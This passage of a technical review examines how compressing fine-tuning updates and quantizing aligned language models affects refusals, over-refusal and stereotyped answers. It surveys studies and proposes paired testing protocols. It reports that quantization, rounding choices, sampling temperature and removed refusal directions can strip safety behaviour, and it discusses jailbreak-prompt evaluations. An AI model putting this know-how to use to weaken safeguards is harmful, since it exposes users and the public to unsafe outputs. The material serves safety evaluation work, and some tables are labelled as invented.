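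More heavily trained models are harder to compress. When Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, increased the number of mathematics examples used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B from 100,000 to 14 million, the average change in a weight grew from 0.0005 to 0.0021. Rounding an update to signs leaves an error proportional to the update's size. Across five extensively fine-tuned models, one-bit updates lost 56% of the gain from fine-tuning on average. Qwen3-4B-Instruct kept 70% of its gain in instruction following, while a reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B kept 1% of its gain in competition mathematics. These figures may understate BitDelta's performance, because Li and colleagues list identical scores for it and for plain one-bit rounding, which suggests that they left out the tuning of the scales. Their own method, which adds a low-rank correction and uses 2 bits per weight in total, lost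 6% of the gain.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that one bit per weight comes to about 3 × 10^9 bits for SmolLM3, a hundred times the size of their compressed training set for school mathematics (3 × 10^7 bits). One bit per weight is therefore a very loose upper bound on how much information fine-tuning adds. BitDelta does have a practical advantage over sending the compressed data, since a server can add a file of signs to the base model immediately, whereas someone who receives the data has to repeat the training.

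### From a trained adapter to a behavioural rate

David and colleagues compress adapters below 1 bit per number and define exactly when to stop compressing. They train a rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices in every layer of a frozen base model stored at 4 bits per weight. They then compress the adapter to a series of sizes without retraining it. At 1 bit per number and above, their standard codec rounds each row of the adapter's two thin factors. Below 1 bit, it deletes some of the 16 directions (each a column of one factor and the matching row of the other) and stores the rest at 1 bit per number.

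They write each compressed adapter to disk, load it back into the base model and measure the loss on held-out examples. (The loss is the average penalty for the model's predictions, so lower is better.) The rate r is the size of the file in bits, including scales and other decoding data, divided by the number of values in the uncompressed adapter. The retained gain is

Retain(r) = (L₀ − L_r) / (L₀ − L_raw),

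where L₀ is the loss of the base model, L_raw the loss with the uncompressed adapter and L_r the loss with the compressed one. The behavioural rate is the smallest measured rate that keeps 90% of the gain:

R*(0.90) = min { r : Retain(r) ≥ 0.90 }.

Suppose the base model has a loss of 1.00 and the full adapter lowers it to 0.60. A compressed adapter with a loss of 0.63 keeps 0.37 of the 0.40 reduction, or 92.5%, and passes. An adapter with a loss of 0.66 keeps 85% and fails.

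The next table compares codecs on a Mistral-7B adapter that had raised GSM8K accuracy by 61.5 points. It reports the gain in accuracy instead of loss. The last column gives the error in the weights as a fraction of their size.

| Codec | Bits per value | Gain kept | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 4 bits | 3.39 | 100.7% | 0.112 |
| Uniform, 2 bits | 1.97 | 98.6% | 0.314 |
| LoRAQuant | 1.59 | 95.4% | – |
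| Uniform, 1 bit | 1.02 | 85.7% | 0.563 |
| Error-minimizing, keeps all rows | 1.03 | 85.9% | 0.561 |
| Error-minimizing, may delete rows | 0.98 | 2.6% | 0.537 |
| Coarse rounding that allows zeros | 0.63 | 61.1% | 0.881 |

The smallest of these files that keeps 90% of the gain uses LoRAQuant, a codec designed for adapters, at 1.59 bits per value. With uniform rounding alone, the smallest would use 1.97 bits. An untested rate between 1.02 and 1.97 might also have passed, so R* depends on which sizes the experimenter tests as well as on the codec.

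### Why weight error misleads

The two codecs discussed earlier, both in the table, kept 3% and 86% of the gain at nearly the same weight error. The error-minimizing one did as well as uniform rounding when it had to keep every row, so deleting rows evidently caused the damage. The coarse code in the table's last row is an even stronger counterexample to the idea that lower weight error preserves more of the gain, since it had by far the largest error and still kept 61%.

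A short derivation explains how this can happen. Let A be the trained adapter, e the error that compression adds to it, and L the held-out loss. For a small error,

L(A + e) ≈ L(A) + gᵀe + ½ eᵀHe,

where g is the slope of the loss at A and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If A sits at a minimum of this loss, the slope is zero and the damage is

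D ≈ ½ eᵀHe.

Squared weight error, eᵀe, counts errors in all directions equally. Suppose an adapter has only two numbers, with a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. An error of 0.1 in the first number has a squared size of 0.01 and does damage of ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. An error of 0.5 in the second has a squared size of 0.25 and does damage of ½ × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125. The second error's squared size is 25 times larger, but it does a quarter of the damage. Squared error and damage are guaranteed to rank errors the same way only if the curvature is the same in every direction the errors can take.

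BitDelta provides independent evidence for this. Its untuned scale minimizes the squared error in the weights, so tuning can only increase that error. Yet tuning raised the chat model's TruthfulQA score from 41.10 to 44.95.

It also matters which layers contain the error. David and colleagues lowered the precision in the early, middle or late third of the layers while keeping the total size of the adapter fixed. Saving bits in the late third consistently did the most harm, although the updates there were no larger than elsewhere. Li and colleagues instead found the early layers most sensitive in most of their fully fine-tuned models. The most sensitive layers for a refusal update could differ from both.

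The formula is more useful as an explanation than as a way to calculate R*. David and colleagues found that its predictions were close to the measured damage above 1 bit per value, but wrong in both size and sign below it, where many adapters reach their behavioural rate. A refusal rate also changes in jumps as individual decisions flip, so it has no curvature to measure. An experimenter would need a smooth substitute, such as the loss on written refusals.

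### How the rate depends on the base model and the data

David and colleagues measured R*(0.90) for the same three datasets on seven base models. Adapters for tagging items in financial reports needed the fewest bits on six of the models, but on Qwen2.5-7B the mathematics adapters needed fewer. Keeping 90% of the mathematics gain took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized in mathematics. The specialized model may need more because it has only subtle corrections left to learn, and R* concerns a share of the gain, however small the gain is.

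These rates are well below the 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues found adapters can memorize, but still large compared with the information in some training sets. David and colleagues taught a model to match 128 items with labels from a set of 16, and varied only the rule that generated the labels, so the labels contained a known number of random bits, from 4 to 512. The behavioural rates did not consistently increase with the number of random bits. Even 0.4 bits per value would be about 17 million bits for a rank-16 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, so R* seems to measure mainly how coarsely one can store a particular trained adapter.

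The pattern is more regular within one dataset and one base model. Training on more distinct examples for the same number of steps raised the rate, while training 16 times longer on the same examples lowered it.

David and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the rate before training. For each training example they computed the gradient g_i of the frozen model's loss, which gives the direction in which that example would push the weights. They averaged the products g_i g_iᵀ into a matrix J, whose eigenvalues λ_j measure the strength of the pushes in each independent direction, and calculated

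log det(I + cJ) = Σ log(1 + cλ_j),

with c a constant. The formula resembles the Gaussian rate-distortion function, added up over directions. It gives a high value when the examples push hard in many different directions, and such an update should take more bits to describe.

The statistic worked on the two models used to develop it. Across 24 training conditions, its rank correlation with R* (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.92 on Mistral-7B and 0.59 on Qwen2.5-7B. David and colleagues then fixed their choice of statistics and tested them on new sets of adapters. The correlation fell to 0.1 on the new Qwen2.5-7B adapters, and it was −0.1 on Llama-3.1-8B and −0.4 on Qwen3-8B, two models not used in development.

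Each of these tests had only four or five datasets, so the correlations are imprecise, but they give no sign that the method transfers. Another gradient statistic ranked the four datasets on Qwen3-8B perfectly, but David and colleagues had not chosen it in advance, and a statistic unrelated to the rate would have a 1 in 24 chance of doing the same. They conclude that predicting R* from the data and the base model alone remains an open problem.

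### Predicting the rate from a shrunken update

Once the adapter has been trained, a simpler estimate works better. It scales the whole trained update, Δ, by a number α between 0 and 1. Many updates are larger than they need to be, and keep most of their gain at a fraction of full strength. The smallest α that keeps 90% of the gain is α90, and finding it takes only five values of α and 64 held-out examples.

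One-bit coding also shrinks an update. If Δ̂ is the one-bit version, its strength along the original direction is

γ = ⟨Δ̂, Δ⟩ / ‖Δ‖²,

where the numerator multiplies the two updates entry by entry and adds up the products. For Gaussian entries stored as plus or minus 0.80σ, γ would be about 0.64. Deleting directions shrinks the update further. If the codec keeps a share p of the directions at 1 bit, the effect on behaviour is roughly that of multiplying the whole update by pγ, and the cost is about p bits per value. The behaviour survives as long as pγ is at least α90, so the cheapest choice is p = α90/γ, which gives

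R*(0.90) ≈ α90 / γ.

Suppose a rank-16 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B keeps 90% of its gain at 0.3 of full strength, and one-bit coding shrinks it to 0.6. The rule gives 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 bits per value, which means keeping 8 of the 16 directions. The adapter has 41,943,040 values, so the file takes about 21 million bits, or 2.6 MB. This is close to the 2.63 to 2.74 MB that David and colleagues report for real adapters with half of their directions removed, at 0.52 bits per value.

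They fixed the rule using six adapters from two base models, then compared its predictions with measured rates for 42 adapters on five other base models. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.068 bits per value, which would be about 0.36 MB in the invented case. On a broader archive of 58 adapters trained on 34 datasets, the error was 0.105 bits per value. The best alternative predictors had errors of 0.076 and 0.177 on the two sets, so the rule had a clear advantage only on the second.

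David and colleagues came up with the rule after they had measured the rates, so all of this evidence is retrospective. They say the rule still needs a test on rates nobody has seen. The reasoning behind it also applies only up to 1 bit per value. If α90 is larger than γ, the formula gives a rate above 1, where the codec keeps every direction and adds precision instead.

### When compression improves the behaviour

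A compressed update can also work better than the original. David and colleagues showed this by training adapters on deliberately corrupted data, in which each mathematics question kept its own correct final answer but was paired with the worked explanation from a different question. On Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 77.6% on GSM8K without an adapter, the results were as follows.

| Adapter size | Clean training data | Corrupted training data |
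|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 83.2% | 23.7% |
| 1.97 bits per value | 83.4% | 23.2% |
| 1.50 bits per value | 82.9% | 27.4% |
| 1.02 bits per value | 82.4% | 65.8% |
| 0.52 bits per value | – | 82.9% |

The corrupted adapter ruined the model's performance at full precision. With half of the adapter's directions removed and the rest quantized to 1 bit, the model did better than the base model and nearly as well as with the clean adapter. Recovery at 1 bit was much weaker on other models, with Llama-3.1-8B rising only from 19.8% to 34.7%.

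The derivation above assumed that training had reached the minimum of the loss that the tester cares about. Corrupted data lead training somewhere else. Let U be the quality of the model's answers and apply the update A at strength α. To second order,

U(α) ≈ U(0) + α gᵀA − ½ α² AᵀHA.

Here g is the slope of U at the base model, and H describes how quickly the benefit turns into harm. If gᵀA is positive, the update helps at first, helps most at strength α = gᵀA / AᵀHA, and does harm beyond twice that strength. With gᵀA = 0.4 and AᵀHA = 1, the full update lowers U by 0.10. Compressing the update with a one-bit code with γ = 0.6 makes it raise U by 0.06 instead, and deleting half of the directions as well increases the gain to 0.075.

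Shrinking is only part of the explanation. David and colleagues split the corrupted update into its 16 singular directions and tested every consecutive group of them. The strongest directions did the most harm, the middle ones helped, and the weakest made little difference. Yet removing the strongest direction raised accuracy only to 30.9%, while a random one-dimensional slice of the update, at 16 bits, reached 80.1%. Several kinds of bottleneck can evidently filter out the damage. David and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether they would also filter out errors that arise naturally in fine-tuning.

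Some evidence suggests a similar effect in safety. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful examples and compressed the resulting update to one bit per weight. On one set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B complied with none before this training, 24% after it and 2% after compression. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 37%, 93% and 69%. Quantizing the whole fine-tuned model barely changed the rates.

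In that experiment the reference model was already aligned and the update made it harmful, so losing part of the update made the model safer. If the reference is a base model and the update contains the safety training, the same loss could remove refusals. In either case, a tester can't assume that behaviour gets steadily worse as the number of bits falls. This is also true across different codecs, since in the codec table above the file with 0.63 bits per value worked far better than the one with 0.98.

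### Measuring the rate for refusal

No published study seems to have measured R* for refusal. David and colleagues included conversations from hh-rlhf, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies, and found that dialogue needed about as many bits per value as their most demanding mathematics data. But they measured how well the model predicted the text, and a model can predict polite conversation well without refusing anything. The nearest equivalent is in *LoX* (2025), which defines the effective rank of an alignment update as the smallest number of directions needed to recover the aligned model's resistance to attacks. This counts directions without limiting the precision of each, so it doesn't give a number of bits.

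The experiment would not be difficult, but it requires choosing the training data first, because R* is specific to one trained adapter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that training on replies that state a refusal leads to more refusals of harmless requests than training on replies that only give the reasons, with comparable safety. Two adapters trained on the same harmful requests with different replies could therefore have different values of R*.

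The training data also need ordinary tasks. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) combines 1,200 refusals with 600 general instructions and 600 worked mathematics problems. Without the mathematics problems, the model learned to answer everything in a line or two, and its GSM8K score fell for that reason alone. A similar mixture would suit a rank-16 adapter on a base model, trained with at least three random seeds.

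The experimenter would then compress each adapter to perhaps ten sizes between 0.25 and 4 bits per value, reload it and test it on harmful and harmless requests. For harmful requests, the retained gain is calculated as before, with the refusal rate in place of the loss. Over-refusal needs a separate limit because fine-tuning usually makes it worse, so there is no gain to retain. In the invented results below, the limit is 2 percentage points above the uncompressed adapter's over-refusal rate.

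| Version | Refuses harmful requests | Gain kept | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Uncompressed adapter | 95% | 100% | 6% |
| 2.0 bits per value | 94% | 99% | 6% |
| 1.0 bits per value | 90% | 94% | 7% |
| 0.75 bits per value | 88% | 92% | 15% |
| 0.5 bits per value | 70% | 71% | 4% |

R*(0.90) is 0.75 bits per value when judged by harmful requests alone. Adding the limit on over-refusal raises it to 1.0, which increases the size of a rank-16 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B from 3.9 to 5.2 MB. It would be prudent to accept a rate only if all higher rates also pass, because behaviour can improve again at lower rates and a single lucky result could otherwise determine R*(0.90).

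Someone who tries ten sizes and reports the smallest that passes will tend to pick one that did well by chance, so the size should be chosen on one set of prompts and scored on another. Neither set should share requests with the training data. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trains refusal on 80 harmful behaviours and evaluates it on 296 others.

The final set also has to be large. With 200 harmful prompts, a measured refusal rate of 88% has a standard error of 2.3 points, which is too large to tell whether the true rate is above the 86.5% needed to keep 90% of the gain. About 1,900 prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.75 points.

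A test for over-refusal should include some harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Kaya uses the 250 safe prompts in XSTest and 210 harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks, and counts the prompts that only the original or only the compressed model refused. The direction of the change differed between models. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B refused fewer of the jailbreak-style prompts than the original did, unlike the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B described earlier. Testing one model for over-refusal would therefore reveal little about another.

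Refusal would also be a good prospective test of the shrinkage rule. Before compressing anything, the experimenter could find α90 from the refusal rate at several strengths, calculate γ from the weights and write down the predicted rate.

The experimenter should then compare the adapter at the measured rate with the 496-bit instruction to refuse harmful requests, testing both on the same prompts. At 0.5 bits per value, the rank-16 adapter would take about 42,000 times as many bits as the instruction. If the instruction failed on jailbreaks or over-refusal and the adapter passed, some of the extra bits might be contributing to the better result, and the experimenter could look for the shortest code that also passes.

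## Testing aligned behaviour in a compressed model

The experiments in the previous section compressed an update and left the base model unchanged. Most people who run a compressed chat model, however, use a copy of the whole aligned model in which quantization has rounded nearly every weight. A test of that copy's behaviour therefore reflects damage to both the update and the base model.

### A paired test

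A tester gives the original model and its compressed copy the same prompts, with the same chat format, sampling settings and limit on reply length, and compares their replies to each prompt. The sampling settings must match because changing them can itself make a model less safe. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example in which lowering Llama-2-7B-chat's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to bypass its safety training.

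The statistics depend only on the prompts that flip. When Kaya tested Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts, the original alone complied with 54 of them and the 4-bit copy alone with 13. The churn is 67 prompts, or 16.8%, and the shift in compliance is (13 − 54)/400, the drop of 10.3 points mentioned earlier. If compression had no net effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and 67 flips would split at least this unevenly about once in two million tests.

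Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. With b flips in one direction and c in the other among n prompts, the standard error of the shift is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which is 2.0 points here. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated samples would give 3.4 points. The formula also shows how many prompts a test needs. If 17% of decisions flip with no net direction, estimating the shift to within 2 points takes about 1,600 prompts. If 3% flip, it takes about 290.

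A small test can easily miss a real change, so the lack of a significant shift doesn't establish that the compressed copy is equivalent to the original. Kaya calls a copy equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within 5 points of zero.

An 8-bit copy serves as a control. Its rounding errors are about 17 times smaller than a 4-bit copy's, so it shows how many decisions flip under a disturbance that should hardly matter. In the setting where 8-bit copies changed 3 to 10% of labels without a net shift, Kaya's 4-bit copies changed 8 to 18.5%. Two sampled runs of the uncompressed Qwen2.5-3B disagreed on 15.1% of prompts, so random sampling alone had a similar effect.

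The tester also needs harmless prompts to measure over-refusal, and a judge whose labels people have checked. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists label 4,268 pairs of questions and replies. Their language model judge agreed with the linguists on 92% of the pairs. The linguists could also mark a reply as ambiguous or as an error, such as gibberish. In a 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe replies fell by 11.8 points, but unsafe replies accounted for only 6.1 points of that, and errors for most of the rest.

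Kharinaev and colleagues also tested a version of Llama with its refusal directions removed. The linguists rated 59% of its replies safe, against 91% for the original. On SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test, both versions scored 73.9%. Including a deliberately damaged model like this one is an easy way to check that a test can detect lost refusals.

Comparing the two models' predictions would take less work than judging their replies. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that KL divergence correlates well with flips in compressed models. But *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), which covers 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed configurations, found that the relationship between divergence and changed tokens depends on the text. The same divergence goes with fewer changed tokens on school mathematics than on natural text. A tester would therefore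 have to calibrate the relationship on refusals, which requires the paired test anyway.

Finally, the tester repeats the comparison at several bit widths, since two points cannot distinguish a gradual loss from a sudden one.

### Stable quality and lost refusals

Many developers check a compressed model's general quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. Sahil Kadadekar examined this shortcut in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, drawn from six models with about 1 to 8 billion weights each. Most are in GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, at up to seven levels of precision. The others use AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

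Kadadekar looked for copies whose refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while their quality score, which measures similarity to reference answers, fell by no more than 2. Nine copies met both conditions. Their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points, and some had better quality scores than the original. A GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B gained 8.5 points in quality while its refusal rate fell by 68.2. Every pair of quality and safety measures in the study correlated positively in some models and negatively in others, so no quality score could replace a safety test.

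| Format | Compressed copies | Stable quality but lost refusals | Largest change in refusal rate, by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The losses of 12 to 68 points come from keyword matching, which is a poor measure of refusal. For one copy of Mistral 7B, keyword matching and a language model judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), which analyses the same 51 combinations, also reports losses scored by the judge. The 68-point loss falls to 44 points, and the losses in the two GGUF copies that met the definition fall from 14 and 12 points to 3.6 each, well below the threshold. A second judge agreed with the first on 89.9%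 of 11,470 replies, so the judge's figures are probably better.

The gap between formats may also come from the software used to run the models. According to Banterhearts, the GGUF copies, including the baselines, ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in Transformers. A difference in chat format or default settings could change refusals without any rounding. The quality scores make this more plausible. In the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a measure of word overlap with the reference answers rose by 26 and 27 points, which rounding alone is unlikely to cause. Scoring the 16-bit model's refusals in Transformers as well would show how much of the gap comes from the software.

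The comparison among GGUF levels doesn't have this problem. Refusal rates changed little down to Q4_K_M, although Kadadekar rejected one of the six copies at that level, which Banterhearts attributes to a change in Phi-2's truthfulness. Below Q4_K_M, the models diverged. Measured by keyword matching, Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell 14 points at Q3_K_S and 57 at Q2_K, while Llama 3.2 3B's rose 19 and 16.

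### A screen based on refusal wording

An aligned model often begins its refusals with the same few words. In the copies that lost refusals, Kadadekar found that openings became more varied and the remaining refusals longer. A score called the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) combines four changes from the baseline: in the share of refusals with the commonest opening, the share of distinct openings, the entropy of the openings and the average length of a refusal. It scales the size of each change to a value φ between 0 and 1 across the study, then adds them up,

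RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄,

with larger weights w for features that tracked refusal loss more closely. In the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the commonest opening's share fell by 33.5 points, the share of distinct openings rose by 40.5 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Its score was 0.43.

With a cut-off of 0.10, the screen flagged all nine dangerous copies for full safety testing, along with a tenth that narrowly missed the definition of dangerous. It put 23 of the 45 compressed copies in a low-risk group. Catching ten out of ten is still compatible with a true catch rate as low as 72%. Kadadekar also chose the features, weights and cut-off using the same copies used to test the screen. Recalculating the weights with each copy left out in turn gave the same result, but that doesn't test the choice of features or cut-off. The share of distinct openings alone was enough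 to identify nine of the ten copies.

The screen has had no outside test. Kadadekar looked for public data and found no collection of full refusals from several compressed versions of one model. The screen's practical value also seems limited, because it needs the copy's replies to harmful requests, and a tester who has those replies can have a judge score them directly. The second judge's 11,470 labels cost only about $25.

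### New stereotypes at three bits

Alignment training also teaches models to withhold judgement. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, measured how well models still do this at five levels of precision. They used 12,148 unanswerable questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. For example, a question might mention an older and a younger person and ask which is forgetful, and the correct answer is that the text doesn't say.

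Rath and Maliakkal had three models answer every question five times at each precision. They then counted the questions on which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotype but a compressed copy did at least once.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
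| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

This count starts from questions with no stereotyped answers, so it can only go up, and a few stereotyped answers would appear by chance if the 16-bit model answered again. The 8-bit column shows that this effect is below 1%. At 3 bits, the compressed copy of Phi-3.5-mini chose the stereotype on 19.5% of the questions where the original had been unbiased. Only 21.1% of those answers had changed at all, so about nine in ten of the changes must have been to the stereotype.

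Answers to some questions changed in the other direction. On questions where the 16-bit models had nearly always chosen the stereotype, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 96% to 71% at 3 bits. But the 16-bit models had answered far more questions without bias, so stereotyped answers rose overall from 17.5% to 24.2%, and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compression makes models lose the ability to recognise when they lack information and fall back on stereotypes from pretraining. General damage could explain part of the result for Phi-3.5-mini, whose perplexity rose by 83%. It is a weaker explanation for Mistral-7B, whose perplexity rose much less and which chose the stereotype more often than chance at 3 bits. According to the study's abstract, perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits in all three models, but the study's measurements show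 this only for Mistral-7B.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found no such trend at 4 and 8 bits. They tested 50 compressed versions of ten models on 13 datasets, and the overall bias scores were as likely to improve as to worsen. Individual responses changed much more. On one dataset, 21% of them flipped between biased and unbiased even where the overall score did not change significantly, although the automatic judge over-reported such flips on some datasets. There were also differences between groups that the overall scores did not show. Biased responses about men rose by 18.6 points in one version, and those about short people fell by 14.1 points in another.

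The two studies used BBQ differently, which may explain why Hua and colleagues saw almost no change in its overall score. They took the option with the highest probability per token as the model's answer, whereas Rath and Maliakkal had the model write its answer. By the probability measure, even the original models gave "unknown" almost no chance, so compression could hardly make them less cautious.

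### The size and the pattern of the rounding error

A 4-bit copy differs from the original by one particular set of rounding errors. Kaya asked whether those particular errors cause a shift in refusals or whether any disturbance of the same size would. The study had three chat models continue a compliant opening, as described earlier, and separately write the whole reply to a jailbreak prompt. The table shows the change in compliance, in percentage points, after 4-bit quantization.

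| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening in place | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Whole reply | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Kaya's own labels gave a larger shift for Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4 points, but the interval ran from 6.0 to 33.4. The result for Qwen3-4B shows why a tester should confirm a finding on new prompts. Its shift was +10.0 on the first 200 jailbreak prompts and +3.8 on the next 400.

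For the two significant shifts, Kaya built a series of full-precision models. Let W be an original weight matrix and E its rounding error, the 4-bit version minus W. The models had weights

W + aE,

where a = 1 reproduces the 4-bit copy, a = −1 reverses every error, and a = ½ and a = 2 change their size. Other controls shuffled the errors within small groups of weights or replaced them with Gaussian noise of the same size.

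| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real error (a = 1) | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the error (a = ½) | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error (a = 2) | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed error (a = −1) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The shift grew roughly in proportion to the real error, and reversing the error reversed the sign of the estimated shift, though neither reversed result is significant alone. The six random-error controls averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, both indistinguishable from zero. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error. If every disturbance to its weights made Llama-3.2-3B more cautious, the random and reversed errors should have done so too.

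These controls don't show that rounding errors are worse than random ones. The random errors shifted Llama-3.2-3B by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.0, so the shift of its 4-bit copy is only about 1.8 standard deviations from their average. The copy's rounding errors may have had an unusually large effect by chance, especially as Kaya chose these two cases because they had shown a shift. Llama's shuffled errors alone also produced an average shift of −4.8 points, which suggests part of its shift comes from where the large errors are and not from their exact pattern.

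A quality check based on perplexity can miss a change in compliance. The half-size error raised Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity on its own harmless replies by only about 0.5%, but compliance fell by 5.8 points.

Other 4-bit methods gave different results on the same models. AWQ copies had exactly as many bits per weight as the standard ones, but AWQ produced a similar shift only in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8) and none in Llama-3.2-3B (+1.0). Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, reduced predictive accuracy the most in all three models, but it barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's compliance (−0.7) and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 16.0 points. A collapse threshold measured with one method therefore may not hold for another, even at the same bit width.

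### Audits that found little change

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from about 322,000 replies by nine models. Quantization to 4 bits lowered the attack success rate or left it unchanged in seven of the nine. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before compression, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher sampling temperatures destabilized individual decisions more than quantization did. However, a lower success rate can come from over-refusal, as it did for Llama-3.2-3B in Kaya's study.

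Kharinaev and colleagues found both reassuring and worrying results among their copies. The table gives the share of replies to their 1,067 difficult questions that the judge scored as safe.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
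| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. In both models, the 2-bit AQLM copy was safer than one of the 4-bit copies. An audit that tested only QUIK would have found no effect on Llama and a loss of 8 points on Mistral.

The audits therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most 4-bit copies shift by a few points in either direction, so the average over many models changes little, but a minority shift much more. The largest 4-bit losses, of up to 68 points, come from the audit that used keyword scoring and changed software between formats, so they deserve less weight than the paired results. Damage is more common at 2 and 3 bits. The average helps in deciding whether 4-bit quantization is generally reasonable, but someone about to release a particular file needs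 to know whether it is one of the exceptions.

### How a small update can survive a larger error

Most 4-bit copies keep most of their refusals, even though rounding can change the weights much more than alignment training did. In Kaya's standard 4-bit copies, the typical rounding error was about 9% of the size of the weight matrix. But rounding errors cancel across a whole matrix in a similar way to the earlier example of a single sum of 4,096 products.

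Take a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W and measure its size by the norm ‖W‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose that alignment training made a rank-one update with a norm of 1% of ‖W‖:

ΔW = 0.01 ‖W‖ u vᵀ,

where u and v are lists of 4,096 numbers, each of length 1. The update responds to inputs that resemble v by adding a multiple of u to the output. Rounding then adds an error E with a norm of 10% of ‖W‖, ten times the size of the update. The part of the error that lies along the update's own direction is

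uᵀEv = Σ u_i E_ij v_j.

If the entries of E are independent, with mean zero and variance s², this sum also has variance s², because the squares of the products u_i v_j add up to 1. The norm of E is about 4,096 s, so the typical size of the sum is

s = 0.1 ‖W‖ / 4,096 ≈ 0.000024 ‖W‖,

or 0.0024% of the norm of the weights. The update's 1% is 410 times larger. The error is spread over 16.8 million independent directions, while the update is concentrated in one.

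The error also disturbs the rest of the output. For an input equal to v, it adds noise with a total length of about 0.16% of ‖W‖, a sixth of the update's contribution. For a typical unrelated input, the error is about ten times larger than the update's effect. If v represents harmful requests, the error on unrelated inputs does little harm to refusals, though it may harm whatever else the matrix does.

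The result depends on how concentrated the update is. If the same update were spread evenly over r directions, its effect along each would shrink by a factor of √r and fall below the total noise at about r = 41. Updates from full fine-tuning may well be spread that widely. Altaf's preference-trained Qwen model had a stable rank of about 5% of the maximum, which would be roughly 217 for a matrix of this width. The strongest direction of such an update would have a size of 0.07% of ‖W‖, which is less than half of the total noise but 28 times the error's component along that direction.

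The weights and the codec completely determine real rounding errors, so the errors are not independent random numbers. The calculation gives E and the update a typical cosine similarity of 1/4,096. If the cosine were −0.1, the error would cancel the update entirely. Errors can align with a behaviour if both involve the same parts of the network. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, attributes refusals lost when the KV cache is quantized to an overlap between the channels that carry refusal and the outliers that a quantizer has to accommodate.

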